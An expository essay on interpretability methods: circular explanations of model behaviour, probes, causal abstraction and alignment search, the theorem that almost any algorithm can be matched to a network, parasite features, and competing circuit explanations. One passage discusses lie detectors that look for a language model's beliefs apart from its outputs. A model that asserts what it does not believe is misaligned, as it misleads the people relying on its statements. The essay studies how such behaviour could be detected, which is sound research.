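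New examples do not help if a more ordinary explanation predicts the same results. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade contained circular reasoning that presented existing knowledge as new discovery. Rubinov advises testing each proposed discovery against a model that contains only accepted knowledge. For the sentiment direction, the ordinary explanation is that it only registers unpleasant words. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 phrases such as "Don't doubt it", in which a negative word has a positive sense. The direction starts out negative at the word "doubt" but turns positive as later layers incorporate "don't". With one method of finding the direction, this reversal happened in 96 per cent of the cases, which could not happen if the direction only registered unpleasant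 words.

The hardest circle to notice arises when a search has access to the answers. In distributed alignment search, a computer adjusts a direction until swapping the values along it between two inputs changes the model's output as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is that the direction carries sentiment, the computer looks for whatever direction turns "great" into "terrible" most effectively. Success on the training examples then shows little more than that the search did its job. (A flexible enough search can even succeed by using parts of a network that normally play no role in the behaviour.)

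Two kinds of evidence can break this circle: new material on which the search did not train, and a direction from a method that never had the answers. Tigges and colleagues provide both. They took each direction from a small set of adjectives in the template, and then counted how often swapping values along it reversed the model's judgement, first on template reviews with new adjectives and then on real reviews:

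| Method | What guides it | Template reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | The model's answers after a swap | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression (a probe) | Labels on the adjectives | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means (sorts activations into two groups) | No labels | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | Nothing | 0% | 0.6% |

The 100 per cent is the least informative of the high figures, because the search trained on reviews built from the same template. The 53.5 per cent on real reviews is better evidence, because the search did not train on any. K-means had no access to labels or answers, so its 72.7 per cent cannot come from training on them. It was not completely independent of the hypothesis, though, because the researchers gave it only strongly positive and strongly negative adjectives to sort. Giving a search too much freedom can also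 make its results generalise less well. When Tigges and colleagues let the alignment search use three directions together instead of one, it did almost as well on the template but reversed only 39.4 per cent of the real reviews.

### Vehicle and content

In the sentiment case, the representation's vehicle is the value along a particular direction in a particular layer, and its content is that the text is negative (or positive). The phrase "negative-sentiment direction" names the vehicle by its content, which makes it easy to assume that the direction has this content without showing that it does.

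A researcher can separate a representation's vehicle from its content by first specifying the direction as a list of weights, without referring to films. The claim that this direction represents negative sentiment is then one of several possible hypotheses. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability, mentions a similar question about image models: does the model represent dogs, or just fluffy-looking things? The vehicle could be the same in both cases, so locating it doesn't settle the content.

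Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out the three conditions for representation that Geiger and colleagues applied to the toy network, and proposed a test for each:

- **Information.** A probe should be able to read the property off the activations for inputs on which it did not train.
- **Use.** If we remove the information and leave everything else as it was, the output should get worse in the way we would expect.
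- **Misrepresentation.** If the activations are wrong about the property and we correct only that error, the output should improve.

The output has to change in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a much higher probability than "are". If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, that is evidence that the model uses this information. If the model now gives "was" a higher probability than "were", its output may be worse, but the intervention must have damaged something else, because the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

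The sentiment direction clearly satisfies the information condition. Radwan's version in Llama-3-8B scored a random positive sentence above a random negative one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. The evidence that the model uses the direction is good but incomplete. Removing it reduces accuracy much more than removing random directions does, but a random direction is a weak comparison. Harding would also want probes for other properties, such as how emotional or grammatical the text is, to give nearly the same readings before and after the removal. Otherwise, accuracy might have fallen because the model lost information about one of those properties.

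The condition that does most to prevent circularity is misrepresentation, the possibility that a representation is wrong. If a direction's content is that the review is negative, human readers can check whether that is true. But if its content is defined as "whatever leads the model to write something negative", the direction can never be wrong, because any negative output would make it correct. When the model calls a favourable review negative, the direction may have wrongly registered the review as negative, or it may have correctly registered it as positive and a later step went wrong. Setting the direction to "positive" should repair the answer in the first case but make little difference in the second. The explanation then does more than restate the output, because it predicts which errors we can repair, and where.

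Tigges and colleagues showed part of this by swapping values to make the model misjudge reviews it had judged correctly, so a wrong value can cause a wrong answer. But they left out the 17 per cent of reviews that the model got wrong, which are the ones Harding's test needs. The direction could explain the model's mistakes, but we won't know whether it does until someone corrects its value on those reviews.

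*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, which requires that error be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. The third condition can also conflict with the first. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for Fred Dretske, a philosopher who analysed representation in terms of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, so information in his sense can never be false. Harding avoids the problem by requiring only a reliable correlation over the whole task, which leaves room for individual errors.

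Geiger and colleagues raise a deeper problem. A network that follows a simple algorithm with one exception also perfectly follows a more complicated algorithm, under which the exception is not a mistake. Similarly, if the sentiment direction registers a sarcastic rave as positive, someone could decide that its content was "positive or sarcastic" all along. Such changes make the explanation circular again, because the content would follow whatever the model did. The obvious safeguard is to decide what the content is before looking at the errors. The task helps here because human readers had rated the reviews before anyone examined the model.

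### Do beliefs and goals fare worse?

Someone might also explain the negative review by what the model believes (that the film is bad) or wants (to put people off seeing it). This explanation is circular if the review is the only evidence for the belief or goal, not because it uses words like "believes" and "wants". It is an easy mistake to make, because most of us are used to inferring what people think and want from what they say.

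Beliefs and goals also pose a problem that the sentiment direction doesn't, because they produce behaviour only in combination, so many pairs of a belief and a goal can fit the same output. A model might give a film a bad review because it believes the film is bad and aims to be honest, or because it believes the film is good and aims to mislead. Without separate evidence for the belief or the goal, a researcher can always adjust one of them so that the pair fits the output.

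A model's beliefs and outputs can disagree, which is one advantage of explaining its behaviour in terms of belief. Williams and colleagues note that, on the usual definition, a liar asserts something without believing it. A lie detector for language models therefore has to find the belief somewhere other than in the output. Early studies trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and one described the result as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes did not generalise well and that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Later researchers responded with new sets of statements and with interventions. Like the dispute over sentiment, the dispute over belief has been about whether the model contains the information and whether it uses it.

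Hornischer and Leitgeb's *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* shows how a vocabulary close to belief can be only partly circular. It treats each neuron as a reason for or against a proposition, such as "this image shows a 3". The strength of the reason is half the logarithm of the change in the proposition's odds when the neuron's activations on a set of labelled images are taken as evidence. This number depends only on the activations and the labels, so calling a neuron a strong reason for "3" only redescribes a correlation. But Hornischer and Leitgeb also intervened on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each digit, they gave the network images of other digits and altered the 20 neurons that were the strongest reasons for the chosen digit. For seven of the ten digits, this made the network report the chosen digit about 60 per cent of the time, which the definition of a reason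 did not guarantee.

Explanations in terms of goals have less support. Williams and colleagues describe the difference between believing something and intending to bring it about as under-investigated in AI systems. A direction that represents "the film gets a bad review" might be part of a prediction, a fear or a plan, and Harding's three conditions do not distinguish these. The emotion directions in Claude raise a similar problem. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they respond to whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and do not by themselves track how any one character feels, including the assistant that the model plays. An active "desperate" direction is therefore not enough to show that the assistant is desperate. Explanations that cite beliefs or goals can pass the test for circularity, but they need more evidence, because a researcher has to establish the attitude and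 who holds it as well as the content.

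## If almost any algorithm can be found in a network, what does finding one show?

A claim about a network's beliefs or its algorithm can avoid circularity and still be false. The weakest evidence for such a claim comes from a probe that reads the relevant property from the activations. The evidence is better if changing the activations changes the behaviour, and better still if a whole algorithm correctly predicts the results of many such changes. Even such a match doesn't prove that the network runs the algorithm, though researchers have often treated it as proof. With enough freedom in how they map an algorithm onto a network, researchers can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

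### Why a successful probe shows so little

Suppose a layer is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same activations. We can then work out any property of the input from the activations by recovering the input first. The property could be a prompt's sentiment, or whether its number of letters is prime. None of this depends on what the network has learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes a proof that a transformer (the design behind most language models) is almost certain to be injective when its weights are still random, if we ignore rounding.

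The toy network, by contrast, is not injective. Its first hidden layer receives only the difference between the two shapes, which is zero for two diamonds and for two squares, so no probe on that layer could distinguish these pairs. A powerful probe's failure can therefore be more informative than its success, since it suggests that the network has discarded the information.

Researchers usually limit themselves to simple probes, such as a weighted sum of activations, because a complex probe might learn to compute the property itself, using the layer only as a copy of the input. They argued for years about how simple a probe should be without agreeing on an answer. Even a simple probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, as the probe for the smiling face's position did.

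Changing the quantity deals with that last worry, but a single change tests only one part of an explanation. Suppose one algorithm for the equality task compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. Another compares the shapes, then computes the answer directly from that result and the two faces. If we reverse the result of the shape comparison, both algorithms give the same new answer. To support the first algorithm over the second, we also have to find a separate result for the face comparison and change it.

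### Matching a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a relation between an algorithm and a network that covers all the algorithm's variables together. It holds if every change to those variables corresponds to a change inside the network, and if changing the network and then translating its new state into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

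The usual change is an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input (the base), replace part of its internal state with the value that part has on another input (the source), then finish the run. In the toy network, let a₁ and a₂ stand for "the shapes match" and a₃ and a₄ for "the faces match". The base is a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown, for which the answer is "yes". The source is two diamonds and two smiles. Copying a₃ and a₄ from the source sets both to zero and changes the output to 0.01, or "no". In the algorithm, the same swap leaves the shapes different but makes the faces match, so the answer also becomes "no".

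Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones give 256 pairs of base and source. The toy network's output matches the algorithm's on every pair, so its IIA for the face comparison is 100 per cent. If we had chosen a₃ alone to stand for "the faces match", the outputs would match on only 176 pairs, or 69 per cent.

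A trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variables and leave the rest unused. After a swap, the inverse function turns the coordinates back into activations, and the run continues. The 45-degree rotation of a₃ and a₄ was a simple alignment map.

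Distributed alignment search finds such a map automatically:

1. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. For many pairs of inputs, a computer works out what the algorithm would answer after a swap.
3. It makes the corresponding swap in the network and adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answer moves closer to the algorithm's.
4. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

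Only the final answers guide the search, which doesn't separately check that the coordinates for "the faces match" carry that information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues limited the search to rotations on their trained equality network, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation or any other linear map.

### A match for every algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves what follows if we allow every invertible map. Under five conditions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce. (Those are the swaps that researchers use in practice.)

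| Condition | What it requires | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could in principle list the inputs one by one | Text and digital images |
| Injective layers | No layer gives two inputs the same activations | Transformers with random weights, but not the toy network |
| Reachable answers | In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it | Most language models in practice, with some theoretical exceptions |
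| Enough room | The network can fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Large networks, for most reasonable algorithms |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task | Successfully trained networks |

The proof depends on the inputs forming a list, even if it is infinitely long, while the possible states of a layer form a continuum, which has far more members. The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It assigns new coordinates to every state that can arise before a swap in that layer, so that no two states share a value on any coordinate. There are always enough real numbers for this. In an ordinary run, each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the coordinate that supposedly stands for "the faces match" also identifies the shapes.

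Now suppose we swap that coordinate for its value on another input. The new combination of coordinates never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can choose which activations it maps back to. The combination determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. By the third condition, at least one state of the layer makes the network produce that answer. Tiny changes to the state don't alter the answer, so infinitely many nearby states produce it too, and at least one of them is still unused. We assign that state to the combination. After we do this for every possible swap, the network and the algorithm always agree.

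Such a map is in effect an enormous table of answers, and writing it would require complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. The paper calls it a form of extreme overfitting, since the map fits the known cases but captures nothing that would hold for others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so the researchers tried to learn one that way.

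### Networks that had learned nothing

The first experiment used a three-layer network trained on the equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the three-step algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With a more flexible map (a small neural network that can run backwards), IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the algorithm therefore depended on the kind of map used.

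The researchers then tried networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The most complex map still reached, in the best of five runs, an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer.

The result was even clearer for language models. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads a text that introduces two people and breaks off as one of them gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi have found a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first (Juana, Kristi, Juana) or second (Juana, Kristi, Kristi). The researchers tested the Pythia models, a family of language models with copies saved at many stages of training. Untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights, reached 100 per cent.

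These results go beyond the theorem, because untrained networks don't meet its fifth condition. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual answer, which here is no better than a guess. But IIA measures what happens after a swap, when a flexible map can send the network to whatever state produces the required answer. The untrained layer only has to preserve the prompt and respond when the map changes its state, because the map has, in effect, learned the task.

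The researchers also followed the 410-million-weight model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, and simpler non-linear maps reached 100 per cent later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. This suggests that a match through a simple map is evidence about what the network has learned. The researchers shared that intuition but could not justify it formally, and they noted that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Using the intuition as a rule would require specifying how much a map's complexity should count against an explanation.

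### Does a rock compute?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem, arguing that on a naive account of computation, almost any physical system performs any computation. Suppose a computation goes through the states A, B, A and C. A rock warming in the sun also goes through a series of states, each slightly different from the last. If we label the rock's first and third states A, its second B and its fourth C, it has gone through the same series as the computation.

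David Chalmers answered that a physical system implements a computation only if it has a separate part for each component of the computation's state, and those parts affect one another as the computation's rules require. The rules must also hold for what would have happened if a part had been in a different state. The rock fails because relabelling its successive states doesn't give it parts that interact in this way.

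The theorem's alignment maps appear to pass Chalmers's test, because they give each variable its own coordinate, and changing one coordinate has exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, and think it probably affects every causal account of computation that philosophers have proposed.

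The coordinates of such a contrived map do not seem to be parts of the network, but it is hard to say what does count as a part. If only neurons count, Geiger and Wu's trained network doesn't implement the three-step algorithm, since no groups of whole neurons matched it closely. If rotated directions count as well, we need a reason to exclude the contrived map's coordinates.

Many researchers consider only linear maps because they hypothesize that networks encode information along directions. The hypothesis has had a lot of success, but it isn't true of every network. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length along that direction, so a symbol that appears twice uses the same direction for both positions. Insisting on linear maps would make us miss some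 real algorithms, but it might still be worthwhile if it ruled out the spurious ones.

### How gender can seem to control a verb

It doesn't rule them out, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* with an example from grammar. In the example, a language model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added neuron has the value −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. The subject's gender doesn't control whether the verb is singular or plural.

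Suppose the model also has a direction for number, with a value of −0.5 for any singular subject, and that it writes "are" when this value is above zero. An alignment map can combine gender and number into one coordinate at 45 degrees to both, (gender + number)/√2. This equals −1.5/√2 for "The man next to the counter" and 0.5/√2 for "The woman next to the counter". Copying the second value into the run on the "man" prompt moves the state by 1 along both original axes. The change in gender, from −1 to 0, has no effect, but the change in number, from −0.5 to 0.5, makes the model write "are". A researcher who saw only the swap might conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

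Sutter and colleagues call this combined coordinate a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates two groups of inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Real models contain many directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, even without neurons added for the purpose.

The algebra shows why linear maps allow this. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map always changes the state as follows:

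new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

Here r is the direction along which we measure the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which we move the state. In a rotation r and w must be the same, so the rotation needs a compromise direction like the 45-degree line. Other linear maps can measure the difference in gender and move the state mainly along number, by a multiple of that difference. The multiple has to be large enough that the difference between a man and a woman changes the verb, but small enough that the difference between one man and another does not.

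Sutter and colleagues proved that parasites can arise in both cases. The conditions are stricter for rotations because a rotation cannot magnify a difference, so the two groups must already be far apart compared with the range of values along the steering direction.

They then searched for the gender parasite in real models, using rotations followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They measured success by how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form over the other one. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer raised these odds about 17-fold with the new maps and about 8-fold with rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised them about 12-fold. Sutter and colleagues left open whether the rotations had found a parasite there too, but the result gives little reason to think that rotations are safe. (For comparison, real agreement between subject and verb in Pythia-1B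 gave an increase of about 74-fold.)

The gender example is easy to reject without any of this analysis. Given "The woman next to the counter", the model writes "is", but an algorithm in which gender controls the verb would output "are". The two match only after a swap. A parasite is much harder to notice when the proposed algorithm also gives the right answers in ordinary runs.

### Carrying the one

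Addition is such a case. At school we learn to add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing 1 and carrying 1 to the tens. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes this as an algorithm that a language model might plausibly use. The algorithm has a variable for whether there is a carry. If we take that variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and put it into 27 + 64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

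Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but earlier researchers could not find the carry variable in it using rotations. Sutter and colleagues found a match using slightly more flexible maps. A natural interpretation is that the variable was there all along and rotations were too limited to reveal it.

Two further experiments count against that conclusion. In one, Sutter and colleagues trained new maps so that the same swap would change the answer by a different amount, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. For every amount, the maps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. No method of addition involves carrying a 7 into the total, so those maps must be joining the carry to an unrelated way of shifting the answer, and the map for 10 could easily be doing the same.

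In the other experiment, they removed the two directions the map had found. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Llama could therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. This doesn't prove that Llama ignores the variable, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Llama may also represent the carry in a way that linear maps cannot find. But the successful swaps are no longer good evidence that it uses the variable the map found.

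Parasites also affect how we should interpret studies of sentiment. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to treat the topic (entertainment or food) as though it determined whether the sentiment was positive or negative. On average, swapping the topic coordinate made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other, even though the adjectives should have determined the answer. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from the training set, so testing on new words did not expose the parasite.

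This weakens the evidence from Tigges and colleagues' alignment search. It is less of a problem for their K-means direction, because K-means finds directions without using their effect on the model's answers. Such a direction could still steer an unrelated output by coincidence. Sutter and colleagues suggest the same might happen with probes and sparse autoencoders.

Their argument depends on being able to call two directions unrelated. They admit this is hard to define for a deep network, and offer two conditions they consider sufficient in general. One is that the two properties have nothing to do with each other in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the first direction doesn't affect how the second steers the output. The first condition clearly fits the gender example but not the carry, which does affect the tens digit, so the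 case against the carry variable has to come from the experiments.

### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, accept that the network implements the algorithm even when the map is contrived, but they deny that this has to explain anything. They illustrate this with a small circuit for the equality task. One of its internal variables, D₁, records whether the shapes match. The other, D₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects at once. No variable records whether the faces match, but we can infer it because the faces match exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. If we translate the circuit's variables this way, we get the three-step algorithm.

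In the three-step algorithm, we can change the result of the shape comparison by changing one variable. Under the translation, doing the same in the circuit means fixing D₁ and also giving D₂ a new rule that uses only the faces. Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation because it gives us control. Every change to the algorithm has a corresponding change to the circuit with the same effect, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. But they recognise that we might not want to explain the circuit's success by saying that it represents whether the faces match.

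They also suggest that the contrived maps are hard to find in practice, which would give the theorem little practical importance. They write that the required interventions were "strikingly difficult" to identify in the work that proved the theorem, and could not be learned there even with reversible neural networks of several layers. But reversible networks did produce the IIA of over 80 per cent on untrained equality networks and 100 per cent on untrained language models.

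The remark does fit one of the algorithms, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map, no better than guessing. Further tests suggested that the layer did contain the first object, so the map was probably not powerful enough to use it. The language-model maps also had a low IIA when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Contrived maps can therefore be hard to find for some algorithms and hard to extend to new material. But researchers can find them easily enough that a high IIA, even on inputs held back from the search, doesn't show that a network had learned the algorithm.

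The distinction between implementation and explanation is useful whether or not the maps are hard to learn. A contrived match answers many of Woodward's what-if questions, but mostly ones about swaps, which never happen when the network runs by itself. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a model's output, but explaining why the model gave its usual answer also requires evidence that the answer depended on the quantities in question.

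Geiger and colleagues think this matters mainly when we want to predict what a network will do with new inputs. If we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network, they find it hard to imagine what more we could demand than a causal match. The addition experiments suggest we could also ask whether the network can produce the behaviour without the parts matched to the algorithm. Llama almost always gets two-digit sums right without the two directions that the map found, so those directions do little to explain why it answers 91 to 27 + 64, although a swap along them can make it answer 81.

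## How many different explanations pass the same tests?

Llama's supposed carry variable passed the swap test, and so did variables that would carry a 7. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that it arises partly because scientists never test a hypothesis alone. To predict a planet's path, an astronomer needs the law of gravity and a list of the other bodies pulling on the planet. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the law, added an unseen planet to the list, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they again proposed an unseen planet, but it didn't exist, and the law needed replacing. Neither failed prediction showed which assumption was wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that we can keep any belief if we are willing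 to change enough of the others.

Swap tests have Duhem's problem because they test an algorithm together with an alignment map. The algorithm that copies the first object scored 50 per cent on the equality task, either because the network didn't use it or because the map was too weak to find it. A successful test is also ambiguous, since several algorithms may pass it.

Statisticians have an exact version of this idea, called non-identifiability. Suppose y = (a + b)x. Measurements of x and y can show that a + b is 5, but no number of them will show whether a is 2 or 4. Finding a and b separately requires another kind of measurement or an extra assumption. The weights of the toy network are not identifiable from its answers either. If we double both weights into a₁ and halve the weights out of it, every output stays the same. Interpretability researchers can read the weights directly, but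 they still have to ask whether their tests could ever single out one explanation.

### Explanations that don't compete

Having two explanations of a network is not always a problem. They may answer different questions, such as why the toy network output "yes" and why one of its weights is −0.99. Or they may say the same thing in different words, such as that a₃ + a₄ is zero when the faces match and that it is positive when they differ.

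Different explanations may also describe redundant copies of the same computation. Suppose an engineer adds a second pair of neurons identical to a₃ and a₄, then halves the outgoing weights of both pairs so that the network behaves as before. One researcher could find the face comparison in the old pair and another in the new pair. Both would be right, unless one claimed that the comparison happened nowhere else.

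Two explanations of the same behaviour are true rivals if they can't both be right, usually because they disagree about what some intervention would do. We only have to choose between explanations that are true rivals. (The contrived maps of the triviality theorem are an awkward case, because they also predict the results of the swaps correctly.) So we can't conclude much from a large number of explanations until we know how many of them are rivals.

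### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests guarantee a unique explanation. The number of possible circuits roughly doubles with each added component, so they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, which is impossible with large ones.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. This is the "same or different" comparison from the equality task, with objects coded as 0 and 1. Several algorithms can compute it. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse, as a₁ and a₂ do in the toy network.

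Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same general strategy but differ in the algorithm or in where they place it. They tried two strategies. A researcher can find a circuit first and then work out what its neurons do, or can start with an algorithm and look for a place where the network might carry it out. Both gave far more than one result:

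| Number | What it counts | Test passed |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Circuits | Each computes XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted |
| 45,543 | Ways to label the neurons of those circuits as logic gates (535.8 per circuit on average) | The labels fit the neurons' activations |
| 159 | Placements of two hand-picked algorithms among the neurons | IIA of 100 per cent |

A diagram in the paper gives 25 "unique abstractions" where the text gives 45,543, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 159 placements include perfect ones for both algorithms, so the swap test could not distinguish between them.

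The counts rise steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that keep most of the network. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

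Much of this growth comes from multiplying the number of options for each part of the explanation. If each of five neurons has three acceptable labels, there are 243 ways to label the circuit, but these are not 243 different ideas about the network.

For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found that four of 56 possible formulas had perfect placements, twelve in all. One formula is "at least one is on, and not both". Another is "it is not true that both are on or neither is". The second puts the same two checks in the same neurons and reverses what counts as on and off, so it restates the first. The other two formulas are related in the same way, which leaves six distinct placements. Most of the remaining differences come from redundant neurons, because two in the first layer both track whether at least one input is on, and two in the second layer both hold the finished XOR. The only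 substantive difference is whether the network repeats one of its checks at the end.

Some of the labels are also different readings of one quantity. In one circuit of this network, a neuron's activation falls as more inputs come on. The search labels this neuron "not both on" with a cut-off near zero and "neither on" with a cut-off of 0.32. A more natural description would be that the neuron tracks how many inputs are on, but the search allowed only logic gates. The experiment proves that these tests fail to single out one explanation, but it doesn't show that the network has thousands of rival explanations. This second network seems to have very few.

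### A dispute about shuffling

Researchers have also arrived at competing explanations without looking for them, while studying networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one equivalent to doing both in order, an operation mathematicians call composition in a group.

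In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and choose the shuffle whose matrix best fits the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied what seemed to be the same kind of network and reported a different algorithm, in which neurons sort the shuffles into classes called cosets. For example, one coset contains all the shuffles that move the third object to second place. If the first shuffle does that, and the next moves whatever is in second place to fifth, then together they move the third object to fifth place. Combining enough facts like this leaves only one possible answer.

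These seemingly rival explanations are hard to tell apart for a mathematical reason. A shuffle of five objects can be written as a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 wherever an object's old position meets its new one and 0s elsewhere. Each entry shows whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset, and multiplying two matrices chains these facts together as in the example. If a network's activations follow these cosets, they will also correlate with the entries of a matrix, so finding the matrix in the activations doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

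*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both accounts had captured part of the structure and missed some of it. The researchers proposed a fuller account and used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running it on every input. For 45 per cent of the networks they trained on shuffles of five objects, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy. The earlier accounts on their own gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the fuller account is better, though it explains the other 55 per cent of networks less well.

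### Looking for a second circuit in GPT-2

Language models are too large for anyone to list all their circuits, but researchers can search for more than one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with GPT-2 small and the task in which Kristi gives the mango to Juana. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They ended up with circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each preferred the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those in either one. (Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.)

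They then ran the search 20 times. Together, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single essential mechanism. Their results suggest a more modest conclusion, that no single connection is essential but the circuits have more in common than an overlap of 4.1 per cent implies. The 11 shared connections alone give the right name over 90 per cent of the time, and a chain of three connections does so 86.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed those three from the existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, about what guessing would give. When they barred new searches from using the three, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. The search succeeded without them only after the researchers split the task in two according to the order of the names. In the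 full model, cutting any one of the three makes almost no difference, but cutting any two lowers accuracy to about 31 per cent.

The three-connection circuit may not work the way the whole model does. It runs from the input through an early layer of neurons to one attention head, and from there to the output. It has no connection into the part of the head that determines which words the head attends to, so the head presumably attends to all of them equally. The researchers who introduced this task found that this head makes the names it attends to less likely as outputs, so the circuit may simply be penalising whichever name occurs twice.

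Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's output also seems to leave less room for alternative circuits. With a different search method, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4 per cent. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent.

### Rare words and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the search method the same and changed the words in the prompts. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after A B C D, some other words and then A B C again. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

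In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37 per cent of their connections on average, and circuits from the same band shared only 38 per cent, so the low overlap between bands is not evidence that the model copies rare words differently from common ones. The researchers also added the connections unique to one band to the core that all the conditions shared. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the added connections were not specific to their band. In this model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common ones, while those found on more common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

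They also checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the main result more convincing, though the two rules differ much more than any two ways of copying a word are likely to.

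### Two auditors, one model

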